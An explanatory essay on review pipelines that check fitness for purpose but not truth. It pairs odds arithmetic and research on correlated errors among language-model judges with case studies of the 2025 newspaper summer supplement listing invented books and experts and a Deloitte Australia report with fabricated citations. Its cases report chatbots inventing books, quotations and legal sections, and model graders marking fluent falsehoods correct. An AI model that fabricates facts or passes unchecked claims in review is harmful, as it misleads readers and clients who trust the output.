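# Review pipelines that check fitness for purpose but never check truth

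## What a review stage can and cannot tell you

Newspapers, consultancies, advertisers and AI companies put work through a review pipeline, a series of stages at which a person or program must approve it before release. Suppose a company plans to post an article on its website stating that 43% of remote workers have skipped a medical appointment for a video call. The writer, or the writer's chatbot, made up the figure. The style editor changes "43%" to "43 per cent", the brand manager likes the sympathetic tone, and the policy reviewer confirms that the article gives no medical advice and names no competitor. All three approve the article without checking whether any survey supports the figure.

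Each of the three ran a fitness check, a stage at which the reviewer judges whether work suits its use by looking at style, policy, brand, format or appeal. At a truth check, someone compares a claim with evidence from outside the document and its author. Here, that would have meant looking for the survey. The 43% is a fabrication, which is content that a document presents as fact but that corresponds to nothing real. The term applies even if the writer copied a chatbot's invented figure in good faith.

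A shared vocabulary and some arithmetic that apply to all nine cases come first. The cases follow in this order: a newspaper supplement, a consulting report, a magazine freelancer, court filings, advertising, content moderation, conference papers, AI reviewers and a chatbot update.

### Fitness for use

The habit of judging work by its fitness comes from manufacturing, particularly from Joseph Juran, an engineer who joined the Bell System in 1924 and later edited the *Quality Control Handbook* (1951). The American Society for Quality's biography, *Joseph M. Juran*, lists the definition of quality as "fitness for use" among his best-known ideas. The definition puts the customer's needs ahead of the factory's specifications. In *Juran on Quality by Design*, Juran calls conformance to specification a dangerous definition of quality for managers. He gives the example of a mimeograph process that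 never fails but that nobody would buy, because a xerographic copier can copy straight from an original. The book also counts reports, plans and advice as products, so the definition applies to documents too.

Juran also doubted the slogan. The book separates two meanings of quality, features that meet customers' needs and freedom from deficiencies, and Juran thought it unlikely that one short phrase could cover both. The doubt seems justified for written work. The article's sympathetic tone is a feature and the invented 43% is a deficiency. Readers notice the tone first, just as Juran observes that first-time buyers see a product's features before finding out about its deficiencies. A copier's owner finds out when it jams, but readers may never find out that a statistic is false.

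The phrase later changed to "fitness for purpose". In a reader comment under Anderson's *Is your product fit for its purpose?* (2010), J. Er Ralston of the Juran Institute said this was because the older wording did not suit service industries well enough.

Truth is still relevant to fitness. Statistics Canada's *Quality Management* defines the quality of statistics as fitness for use or purpose and lists accuracy and reliability as one of its six dimensions. Wang and Strong's *Beyond accuracy* (1996) applied "fitness for use" to data and asked people who work with data what they wanted from it. In the main survey, 355 business-school alumni rated 118 attributes from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important). "Accuracy" ranked first with a mean of 1.77, just ahead of "correct" at 1.82. The framework built from the answers has 15 dimensions, with accuracy and believability listed separately.

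A fitness review that followed its own definition would include truth. The problem is how the work is divided. One reviewer checks style, another checks brand and a third checks policy, but nobody is assigned accuracy, and each reviewer can assume that one of the others is checking it.

Language models make false claims harder to catch in a review that checks only fitness for purpose, because what they invent usually fits. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A model learns the regularities that recur in its training text, such as grammar, spelling and politeness, but it can't work out a one-off fact like a birthday from them. Scoring that gives credit only for right answers then rewards a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum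 and colleagues, 2025), includes a small demonstration in which three chatbots, without searching the web, were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and another "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning". All three got both the title and the year wrong, but a style editor would find nothing to correct in those titles.

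### The arithmetic

Two numbers settle what a stage does for truth. Let aᵢ be the probability that stage i passes a sound item, and bᵢ the probability that it passes a fabricated one. Start with S sound items and F fabricated ones. After the first stage about S × a₁ sound items and F × b₁ fabricated items remain. The ratio of fabricated to sound items, which is the odds that an item is fabricated, has therefore gone from F/S to F/S × b₁/a₁. The second stage multiplies the odds by its own ratio, and so on down the line:

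odds after review = odds before review × (b₁/a₁) × (b₂/a₂) × … × (bₙ/aₙ)

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, with each approval as a piece of evidence. A stage affects the odds only through the ratio b/a. A style editor who rejects three in ten articles for clumsy prose is strict, but if clumsiness is unrelated to truth, fabricated articles pass at the same rate as sound ones. The ratio is then 1, and the odds don't change. Adding more editors of the same kind doesn't change them either.

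Suppose 1,000 items enter a review pipeline, 100 of them fabricated, and each of four fitness checks passes 70% of both the sound and the fabricated items that reach it. About 24% of the items survive all four checks (0.7⁴), which leaves 216 sound items and 24 fabricated ones. The pipeline has rejected about three-quarters of the items, including 684 sound ones, but a surviving item is still 10% likely to be fabricated, the same as before review.

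The review removed 76 fabrications, as many as random selection with the same pass rate would have removed. A publisher with 240 slots will keep commissioning until they are full, and about 24 of them will then contain fabrications.

Setting b equal to a, if anything, overstates how well the fitness checks work. A writer who invents a survey can choose the number that suits the headline, while one who reports a real survey has to use what it found, including awkward percentages and dull quotations. If fabrications pass each stage at 80% while sound items still pass at 70%, about 41 fabrications survive alongside the 216 sound items. Their share of the output grows with each stage and reaches 16%. The 80% is only an illustration, but it is plausible that fabrications pass more often than sound items, at least with automated reviewers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes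 how language models that grade other models' answers favour longer responses even when these contain errors, and often mark fluent falsehoods as correct.

A truth check has a detection rate, the share of false items it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of sound items it wrongly flags. If the first pipeline adds one truth check with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and every flag stops the item, the check passes 10% of fabrications and 95% of sound work, a ratio of about 0.105. That cuts the fabricated share to about 1.2%.

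| Pipeline | Sound items released | Fabricated items released | Fabricated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Four fitness checks, everything passes at 70% | 216 | 24 | 10% |
| Four fitness checks, fabrications pass at 80% | 216 | 41 | 16% |
| Four fitness checks at 70%, plus one truth check | 205 | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| One truth check alone | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |

The share in the last column is the same whether the truth check runs alone or after the four fitness checks. The fitness checks may well have made the articles clearer and prevented one or two complaints to the company.

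### Laundering

Readers rarely see a pipeline in this detail. They may know that four reviewers approved the article and judge it by that number. If a reader assumes each approval halves the odds of fabrication, four approvals reduce the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 144, and the reader expects about 0.7% of released items to be fabricated. In the first pipeline, the true share is 10%, about fourteen times as high.

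Laundering means passing content through a review that increases readers' trust in it without making it more likely to be true. In Wang and Strong's terms, the review increases believability but not accuracy.

A reader might reasonably assume that each of four approvals halves the odds that an item is fabricated. That only requires a fabricated item to be half as likely as a sound one to pass each review, which sounds like a low bar. A single truth check could justify as much confidence as all four halvings if it caught about 94% of fabrications with a 5% false-positive rate. But four approvals look the same from outside whether or not any reviewer checked for truth.

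Laundering also doesn't require anyone to intend it, since all four reviewers may have done exactly what their employer asked. It depends on the audience as much as on the pipeline, because a reader who knows that the stages covered style, brand, policy and format has no reason to change their estimate from 10%. Telling readers what each reviewer checked would remove the false confidence, but the 24 fabrications would remain.

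### Where the model is too simple

The worked example assumes that the stages are independent. Strictly, a₂ and b₂ should be pass rates among items that passed the first stage. The formula is then exact, but a reviewer's pass rates on material no one has screened are no longer the right inputs. For fitness checks, this hardly changes the fabricated share. Four editors with identical taste would pass 700 items instead of 240, and 70 of the 700 would be fabricated, which is still 10%.

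For truth checks it matters a great deal. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of language models that judge the same fixed claims, and give the exact probability that both accept a false one:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, two checkers that err independently both accept 0.5% of false claims. If every mistake of the better checker is also a mistake of the other, both accept 5%, ten times as many, with no change in either checker's accuracy. If a second truth check has the same 90% detection rate as the first, independent errors let 1% of fabrications through both. At a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' written verdicts, 3.25%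 get through. With complete overlap, 10% get through, because the second check catches nothing the first missed.

Picking checkers from different model families, such as those of rival developers, may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read models' verdicts from their internal activations. With the first, using different families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, joint acceptance rose slightly.

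Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people per item. The nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges. On questions of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got an item wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Using better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were also more correlated.

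Some fitness criteria do correlate with truth. For example, a house style might require a named source and year for every statistic. Writers with a real survey can usually comply, and some who invent their figures won't bother. If one of the four stages worked like this, passing 70% of sound items but only 50% of fabricated ones, the fabricated share would drop from 10% to about 7%. That gain is probably fragile, because a chatbot can invent a source as easily as a figure, and once it does, the pass rate for fabricated items rises back towards the rate for sound ones. Checks for internal consistency are similarly limited. They catch percentages that add up to 130, but not an invented survey whose percentages add up to 100.

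Editing can also make a later truth check less effective. The reviewers in the example accept or reject a text, whereas a style editor more often repairs it. If the editor removes an odd phrase or a vague "reportedly" that would have made a fact-checker suspicious, the fact-checker may catch a smaller share of errors. How often this happens is unknown.

Finally, the table assumes that someone acts on every flag. Juran describes quality control as three steps: evaluate actual performance, compare it with the goal, and "act on the difference". Pipelines often omit the third. If an editor overrides half of the truth check's flags at random, the check in effect passes 55% of fabrications and 97.5% of sound items, and the fabricated share ends near 6% instead of 1.2%, even though the checker is equally skilled in both cases.

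### Blocking and independent checks

A blocking check is one that an article must pass to be released, however well it does in the other stages. If a check isn't blocking, good marks elsewhere can outweigh a correct flag. Suppose five reviewers score an article out of ten, and the publisher releases anything that averages at least seven. Four reviewers check fitness for purpose and give it nine. The fifth checks truth, finds that the survey it cites does not exist, and gives it one. The average is 7.4, so the publisher releases the article.

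A fair argument against making a truth check blocking is that it also stops sound work. In the worked example it stops about 22 fabrications and 11 sound items, so one flag in three is wrong. That proportion rises as fabrications get rarer. If only 10 of 1,000 items were fabricated and the truth check stood alone, it would flag nine of them along with about 50 sound ones, and an editor who saw five false alarms for every real one might soon start approving flagged items anyway. A publisher can pay for a second look at flagged items or accept the loss of sound work. Making the flag advisory is cheaper than either, but it gives up much of the check's benefit.

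An independent check does not rely on material supplied by the author or by an earlier stage. If the policy reviewer asks the writer where the 43% came from and confirms that it matches the writer's summary of the survey, the reviewer has only checked that the writer is consistent. Reliance on an earlier stage is harder to notice, but a second reviewer who starts from the first reviewer's notes also starts with any mistakes in them.

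Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a medicine before one of them gives it. In some of these checks, the second nurse works out the dose from scratch. In others, called primed checks, the second nurse confirms an answer that a colleague has already provided. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, report adherence above 90% where only about 1% of checks were fully independent, and no significant benefit from primed checks. They also warn that studies often count the record of a second check as the check itself. The evidence that double-checking reduces errors is thin. An earlier review they cite found three good-quality studies, of which one showed a significant association, one showed none and one reported only adherence.

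*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have intercepted at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the two nurses went over the wrong step together and did not recognise it as wrong. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, calls the two-signature routine there "performative at best". One nurse saw little point in repeating the whole process for a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Skipping the repeat may be a sensible way to save time on a busy ward, and recomputing a dose is easier than tracing a survey, but a second signature obtained this way adds little evidence beyond the first.

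A check can be blocking or independent without being both. An editor who refuses any article with an unsourced figure is running a blocking check, but the writer of the remote-work article can pass it by inventing a footnote. If a researcher searches for the survey, finds nothing and leaves a comment in the margin, that check is independent, but the brand manager can still publish the article.

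## A newspaper supplement that recommended books nobody had written

Three reviewers read the article with the made-up remote-work figure, but no editor at the Chicago Sun-Times or The Philadelphia Inquirer reviewed the summer supplement that both papers distributed in May 2025. "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer" ran to 64 pages in Chicago and 56 in Philadelphia. It included recipes, advice on hammocks and a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist.

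Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, had got the list from a chatbot. He was writing for King Features, a Hearst unit that supplies newspapers with comics, columns and ready-made inserts. King Features licensed the supplement to the two papers, and each put its own name on the cover.

### Books, professors and a park official

The list put ten invented books, credited to real novelists, ahead of five real ones published between 1954 and 2012. According to Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List*, most of the blurbs for the invented books mentioned one of the author's actual successes and presented the new title as a follow-up. Delia Owens, who wrote *Where the Crawdads Sing*, supposedly had "another atmospheric novel", this time set in Utah. Isabel Allende was credited with a climate novel called *Tidewater Dreams*.

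The list worked well as summer journalism. The names were famous, and each new novel sounded like something its supposed author might write, so an editor reading for tone and appeal would have had little reason to question it. Searching for the titles on a bookseller's website would have revealed the problem within minutes, though this check became slightly harder once the story was out. Mediaite noticed that Amazon's search box had begun to suggest "tidewater dreams by isabel allende", even though the search returned only Allende's other books.

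The supplement's experts took more work to check. An article on hammock culture quoted a "Dr. Jennifer Campos", professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado, citing a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Contemporary Ethnography*. Miller (2025) reports in *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)* that the technology site 404 Media searched the journal and found nothing by Campos. The only Jennifer Campos on the university's website was a graduating student who works in advertising. The same article described Brianna Madia, the real author of a book about living in a van, discussing hammocks with *Outside* magazine in 2023. The magazine had interviewed Madia in 2017 and 2019, but neither interview mentioned hammocks.

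Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, found two more errors. Cornell University told them that it employed no food anthropologist called Catherine Furst. Mark Ellison, whom the supplement quoted as a coordinator at Great Smoky Mountains National Park, is a real person who works in the region, but for a forest-therapy company he founded. He had also written about hammocks for North Carolina's tourism board, so a quick web search would have seemed to confirm the quotation. Ellison told Beres and Warzel by email that he had never worked for the park service or communicated with Buscaglia.

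### Who approved it, and on what grounds

Buscaglia started work in February for a March deadline, with no particular city in mind and without knowing which papers would run the list. That account comes from *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*, a Washington Post story that the Indianapolis Business Journal reprinted. He considered checking Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, or phoning local bookshops, but then asked a chatbot, which produced the plausible list he needed by the deadline.

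He made no excuses for this, but he did his freelance work late at night after a day job at AT&T, and he told Beres and Warzel that he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. He also felt that anyone ordering 48 stories knew he couldn't write them all himself.

His explanation that he normally checks his material and missed it this once is harder to accept because the invented experts were in other articles. He was taken aback when Beres and Warzel told him about Ellison. "I thought I sourced it," he said, meaning that he believed the quotation came from a magazine or website. He usually found a claim online and said where he had found it. That works when a writer has the page open. But a chatbot can supply both the quotation and the magazine's name, and a writer who copies them can attach a source to a claim without having checked either one.

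It is unclear what Buscaglia expected King's editors to catch. He said that he sent in a first draft and that King apparently accepted it without substantive changes. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, could not establish who at King was responsible for editing the copy. King's chief executive, C.J. Kettler, declined to comment for Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, an article for communications professionals, and a spokeswoman would not answer written questions about the company's AI policy. King may have made no substantive changes because an editor read the draft and liked it, or because nobody read it.

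King said that it strictly forbade staff and freelancers to create content with AI, and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it. If King relied on writers to disclose using AI, the rule depended on the one person with a reason to hide it. The rule also governed how content was made, not whether it was true, so Buscaglia could have invented Catherine Furst without AI and not broken it.

The Sun-Times's circulation department, which handles subscriptions and delivery, made the decision. Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's non-profit owner, Chicago Public Media, explained the department's reasoning in a letter to readers on 29 May, which Mariotti quotes at length in *Why Did No One at the Chicago Sun-Times Read a Fake … Book List?* The department was trying to keep the paper's finances stable, and it trusted that King's work would meet "a level of editorial rigor" matching the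 company's own. It sent no pages to the editorial team.

Bell's part came earlier, when she took over in September 2024 and somebody asked her whether the paper should continue with King's special editions. "I didn't deeply investigate the editions and quickly approved the team", she wrote, giving as her reason "Let's not sacrifice any revenue." Telander, who had left the paper in a round of buyouts that spring, takes this to mean, in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, that fact-checking wasn't worth the bother while there was money to be made. That reading seems a little unfair. By her account, Bell was answering a question about whether to keep a product, and nothing in the quoted passage suggests that anyone raised fact-checking, which is also a failing but a more ordinary one. She also answered some months before Buscaglia began writing, so she can't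 have been judging his text.

Victor Lim, a spokesman for Chicago Public Media, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody there had reviewed this insert and that the company had not historically reviewed the inserts it bought from King. Because King was a newspaper publisher, he explained, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this".

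The Inquirer has published less about its side. Its publisher, Lisa Hughes, told Bauder that the paper had been getting comics, puzzles and other material from King for more than 40 years, and that the newsroom had no role in producing these features. It is not known who in Philadelphia chose "Heat Index" or whether that person read any of it.

### A check that each party placed somewhere else

Ragan considers the circulation department's trust in King reasonable, and up to a point it was. King belongs to a very large publisher and had delivered usable material for forty years. But much of that material was comics, puzzles and horoscopes, which contain few facts to get wrong, so King's record was weak evidence that it checked facts with experts.

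The Sun-Times also had an earlier warning. In 2012, it and the Chicago Tribune stopped using the content supplier Journatic after accusations of fake bylines and plagiarism, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025).

Trust of this kind also makes one's own checking seem less worthwhile. Suppose the circulation department believed that King's editors caught 90% of inventions. Of ten invented books, it would then expect one to reach Chicago. An editor there with the same detection rate could expect to catch an average of 0.9 invented books by reading 64 pages, which is hard to justify at a paper that had just cut a fifth of its editorial staff. In fact all ten arrived, and that editor would have caught about nine. King could have reasoned the same way about a writer who usually checked his sources. Given these beliefs, each party can reasonably skip its own check, which leaves the pipeline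 with no truth check.

The supplement did pass through a review pipeline, though one could object that there was only a careless writer and a lot of people not reading. King accepted the copy, and the circulation department selected the insert under an arrangement that Bell had renewed. Each of them could have stopped it, but only King's decision had to be about the text. The people in Chicago were judging a supplier by its reputation and by what the deal did for the budget. Approving a text unread does no more to check its truth than a style editor's approval does. But a publisher with a style editor can fix the problem by asking that editor to search for a title or two, whereas the Sun-Times had nobody in place to ask.

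### The name on the cover

Newspapers have long printed material bought from other companies, and Axios notes that they usually label it. But the cover of this section had "Chicago Sun-Times" above the title and did not mention King. The reading list ran opposite an advertisement asking readers to donate an old car and "fund the news you rely on".

The book list gained credibility from appearing in the Sun-Times without having passed even a fitness review. Readers who trusted the paper's reporters had good reason to trust the list too, though it didn't deserve it. When the story broke, the paper said, truthfully, that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the section, but readers had no way of knowing that until then. In a fuller statement later that day, which Miller reproduces, the paper called the missing label "equally unacceptable" alongside the errors. The Sun-Times Guild, the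 journalists' union, said that its members had not known about the section and that its main worry was the paper's relationship with its audience.

### How readers found out

The Inquirer published "Heat Index" on Thursday 15 May and the Sun-Times published it on Sunday 18 May. Ragan gives the most detailed account of what followed. Around dinnertime on Monday, a book blogger known as Tina TBR posted a photograph of the list to Instagram and pointed out that many of the titles were fake. A follower posted it to Bluesky at 6:04 the next morning, Chicago time, and hundreds of people commented. At 8:44 an executive emailed Bell, who thought the photograph was an AI-generated joke. At 10:46 404 Media published *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, which included Buscaglia's admission.

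The Philadelphia edition had been in circulation for four days, and the Chicago edition for more than one, before anyone raised a public alarm. The writer Dan Sinker, quoted at length in Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, concluded from the delay that the readers didn't care either. Some surely didn't, but many subscribers never open an insert, and those who do aren't reading it to find mistakes. One commenter on Miller's post had looked through the section on the Sunday night, thought the prose sounded like AI, and wondered whether he could really tell the difference. His suspicion was right, but he apparently didn't pursue it, and most people wouldn't with a free summer guide.

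The book list exposed the supplement's fabrications because it happened to reach people who knew the subject. Keen readers of Allende or Andy Weir have a fair idea of what those authors have published, so they can check a list independently. Few subscribers know as much about professors of leisure studies. The invented experts, Campos, Furst and Ellison, were discovered after the list had made journalists suspicious of everything else. If Buscaglia had taken his 15 books from a bookshop's website, those experts might well have gone unnoticed.

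On 29 May, the day of Bell's letter and eleven days after publication, the Sun-Times editorial staff reported further errors in the supplement, so the newsroom was evidently able to check it.

### New rules for bought-in pages

King dismissed Buscaglia. King had first told the Inquirer that a "handful" of publications had used the supplement, but two days later it said only two had. Both papers removed the section from their digital editions. The Sun-Times promised not to charge subscribers for the edition, which it had been treating as premium.

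Gabriel Escobar, editor of The Philadelphia Inquirer, said in the paper's article *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* that the paper was looking at ways to vet supplements better. He called the use of AI a serious breach of the paper's own policies, but a ban on AI at the Inquirer would have had the same weakness as the ban at King.

Chicago Public Media went further with a new editorial policy, which requires licensed content to be labeled with its source and to look different from the newsroom's own work. A new Standards team, with editors from the newsrooms, must also review it. Chicago Public Media had circulated a first draft of an AI policy to its staff earlier in the year, but Ragan points out that even a finished one would not have covered an outside supplier's pages.

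The labelling rules deal with misplaced trust. They would have told readers that "Heat Index" came from King, but the ten nonexistent books would still have been in it. Only the review by editors could have kept them out, and only if somebody looked up the titles. Looking up 15 books is easy, but checking a whole section that advertised 303 things to do, taste and try, and also quoted experts, takes much longer. A paper that bought the insert to save money may not want to pay for those hours.

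## A consulting report whose false references came from formatting

Nobody at the Sun-Times read "Heat Index" before it went out. By contrast, before Deloitte Australia delivered a report on welfare penalties in July 2025, people at the firm had reviewed parts of it and an official at the client had tested the links in its footnotes. The report still cited books that did not exist and quoted a judge from paragraphs no judge had written.

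The client was Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which paid about A$440,000. Its Targeted Compliance Framework penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations, for instance by pausing their payments. According to Austaxpolicy's summary, the review focused on whether the rules coded into the framework's IT system could be traced to law and policy. Deloitte wrote a Statement of Assurance, dated 18 June, and a Final Report of 237 pages, dated 4 July.

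### A request to complete the citations

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September 2025 to the Department of Finance, which later released it under freedom-of-information law. DEWR had agreed to one use of generative AI, a tool that helped analyse the system's code. At the end of the review, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, for two "publishing related tasks". The team asked for a shorter version of its summary of a court case, and supplied a source list and draft citations for the AI to "complete and format" according to a style guide. Deloitte's investigation confirmed that the tools had put errors into the footnotes and the reference list, so by its account the fabrications came from a step meant to make the report fitter for its purpose.

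The problem is the word "complete", because completing a citation adds facts, while formatting one changes only its punctuation and the order of its parts. If a style guide requires a page number and the draft has none, somebody has to open the book. A language model can fill the gap with a plausible number instead, and Kalai and colleagues expect models to guess this kind of one-off fact. The gap was also useful, because an editor who saw an incomplete citation might have asked where it came from.

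The earlier arithmetic assumed that each stage only passes or rejects items, but a stage that rewrites them can turn sound items into fabricated ones, and a truth check can't catch fabrications added after it. In the worked example, a single truth check released 855 sound items and 10 fabricated ones. If a later formatting step falsified 5% of the sound items, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 53 of the 865 would be fabricated, raising the fabricated share from 1.2% to 6.1%. Running the same check after the formatting instead would lower that share to about 1.8%.

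The Final Report six times cited a book that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, never wrote. It attributed to her *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* and gave page numbers in each citation. One page range, 112–15, also appeared in a citation to a second Crawford book that did not exist.

Terry Carney's 2024 article in the *Journal of Social Security Law* is real, but the report gave it a false title and cited it in support of a modular design for the IT system. According to the journalist who first questioned the report, the article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning too many conditions on payments.

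The court case was Deanna Amato's challenge to a welfare debt. The report quoted "Justice Davis" (the judge's name is Jennifer Davies) as saying that "the burden rests on the decision-maker", and cited paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's orders contain neither the quotation nor those paragraphs, and the cited case number belonged to an unrelated migration case. Deloitte said it had asked the AI only to shorten a summary. If that summary was accurate, the AI added the quotation while shortening it.

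### How far the explanation goes

On 22 August, Deloitte sent DEWR a list of corrected references, which DEWR has since released. If the AI had only garbled real citations, each correction should resemble the entry it replaced.

| Reference in the July report | Deloitte's correction | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" (2024) | Carney, "Automation and conditionality" (2024) | Author, journal, year and issue |
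| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (2021) | A chapter by Bennett Moses, Boughey and Crawford in *The Automated State* (2021) | One author, publisher and year |
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* (2021) | *Interpreting Executive Power*, edited by Boughey and Crawford (2020) | One name and the publisher |
| Carolyn Adams, "Choice, Responsibility and the Regulation of Behaviour" (2012) | Adams, "One office, three champions?" (2014), plus an article by Baldwin and Black (2008) | The author |

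Formatting explains the Carney footnote well but the Adams footnote badly. The Adams replacement has a different title, journal, year and subject, and Deloitte added a second article by other people, which looks more like a search for something suitable to cite. DEWR's staff had their own idea of the real book behind the third entry, *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* (2017), so even identifying the correct source was guesswork.

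Two web addresses in the footnotes also end with a site's name, a plus sign and a number, which looks like text copied from a chatbot's source labels. Someone may have used a chatbot to find sources as well as tidy them, though completing the references could have left the same traces. Deloitte's account is probably true of some of the false references and incomplete for others.

### Three reviews before publication

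The engagement team reviewed the AI's output first. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that the team had training in "reviewing all outputs against source materials", and that its review had corrected some errors and missed others. Comparing the citations with their sources would probably have exposed a nonexistent book, because the reviewer couldn't have found a copy. The team may have compared the citations with the style guide instead, or looked up only a few.

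Nobody outside Deloitte knows what the firm's own quality process covered. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote to DEWR's secretary on 14 October that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion", but she did not name the processes.

The September letter describes a review that took place but missed things, while the apology describes one that was not carried out properly. Both can be true if the team glanced over the output and nobody more senior checked it. The difference matters to a client because a better method can fix a weak check, but somebody has to enforce a check that was skipped. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) quotes an unnamed source who gave a third version, in which Deloitte's internal review linked the problems to human error and reached no conclusion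 about AI.

DEWR's review before acceptance is the best documented. On 1 July, three days before delivery, an assistant director emailed Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues with the footnotes and references". The issues were broken links in 11 footnotes and page-numbering problems on three pages. Under the agreed timetable, DEWR had until the next day to send further edits, and Deloitte would then fix the formatting and remove the "draft" watermark.

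Testing links comes close to checking truth, because a working link shows that a page exists. But it can only test references that have links. The official reported the broken link in footnote 47, but testing links could not have caught the invented Crawford book in footnote 48, which was cited without one.

DEWR had more reason than the Sun-Times to trust its supplier, because it was paying specifically for assurance. In a letter of 8 September that DEWR also released, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw wrote that the department had "expected the highest level of quality assurance".

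### A reader who knew the literature

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors by reading the report. When he saw that it credited Crawford with a book outside Crawford's field, he knew at once that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Like the readers who spotted the false Isabel Allende novel, he could check the claim against what he already knew.

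The *Australian Financial Review* put his concerns to DEWR on 22 August, after Crawford had confirmed that neither book existed. Deloitte told DEWR the same evening that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". It said in a draft press statement that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". That was a fair description of the error in Carney's article, but the books had no corresponding sources. Five days later the newspaper asked about the Amato quotation, which was in the body of the report.

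DEWR's staff then checked the references in both documents line by line and marked 59 for review, 13 in the Statement and 46 in the Final Report. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought*, calls this a "quick review" that the department began reluctantly. Not all 59 were fabrications, since some had a misspelt author or the wrong parliamentary committee, and a few cited policies that had changed since. Staff could not find the source or the section of law for a little under half.

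The check had weaknesses. Staff flagged three footnotes for giving an Ombudsman's report the wrong number, but passed the same mistake in two others. They marked interview records as accurate while noting that they were held on file and not publicly available. Even so, this was a truth check, and it found far more than the four sources in the newspaper's first enquiry.

In a letter of 8 September, Rishniw disputed Deloitte's claim that it had told DEWR what caused the errors. He wrote that Deloitte had apologised for "poorly transcribed" citations but had never mentioned AI as the cause. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the fee, and Deloitte agreed.

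Deloitte delivered a new version on 26 September, after what it called a comprehensive independent review under its chief risk officer. The new methodology section disclosed the code-analysis tool that DEWR had approved. Deloitte's letter listing the changes did not mention the AI it had used on the citations, although by its own account that AI had produced the false references.

Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported new citation errors in the revised version. Two academics questioned the relevance of their work to the report and were concerned that Deloitte had merely replaced nonexistent works with real ones that had little or no bearing on welfare compliance. DEWR had described the September changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". It replaced that version on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, which its web page, *Targeted Compliance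 Framework Assurance Review*, does not describe.

### Whether the findings survived

Deloitte said the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". DEWR agreed that the substance remained. Rudge told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI".

Deloitte has a reasonable case. Its main findings were about poor documentation and undetected defects in the software, and it also drew on interviews and internal records. An invented law book doesn't show that those findings are wrong. Rudge's objection seems to go too far, since DEWR had approved the AI tool for the code and no one has shown that the tool's analysis failed. But Rudge was right that readers of the first version could not judge that method, because Deloitte had not disclosed it.

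Both documents cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the main Act, the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, but DEWR's staff found no such sections. These false references are more serious than a false reference to a textbook because Deloitte's job was to compare the code with the law. They don't prove that Deloitte tested any rule against a nonexistent section, but they are a good reason to check.

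Deloitte's defence of the Carney citation is also weaker than it first appears. The firm called the conflict "largely academic in nature and in our view misguided", arguing that Carney objects to inflexible systems and that a modular design would make the system more flexible. Even if this is right, it only shows that the recommendation is compatible with the article. A reader who sees a footnote after a recommendation expects the source to support it.

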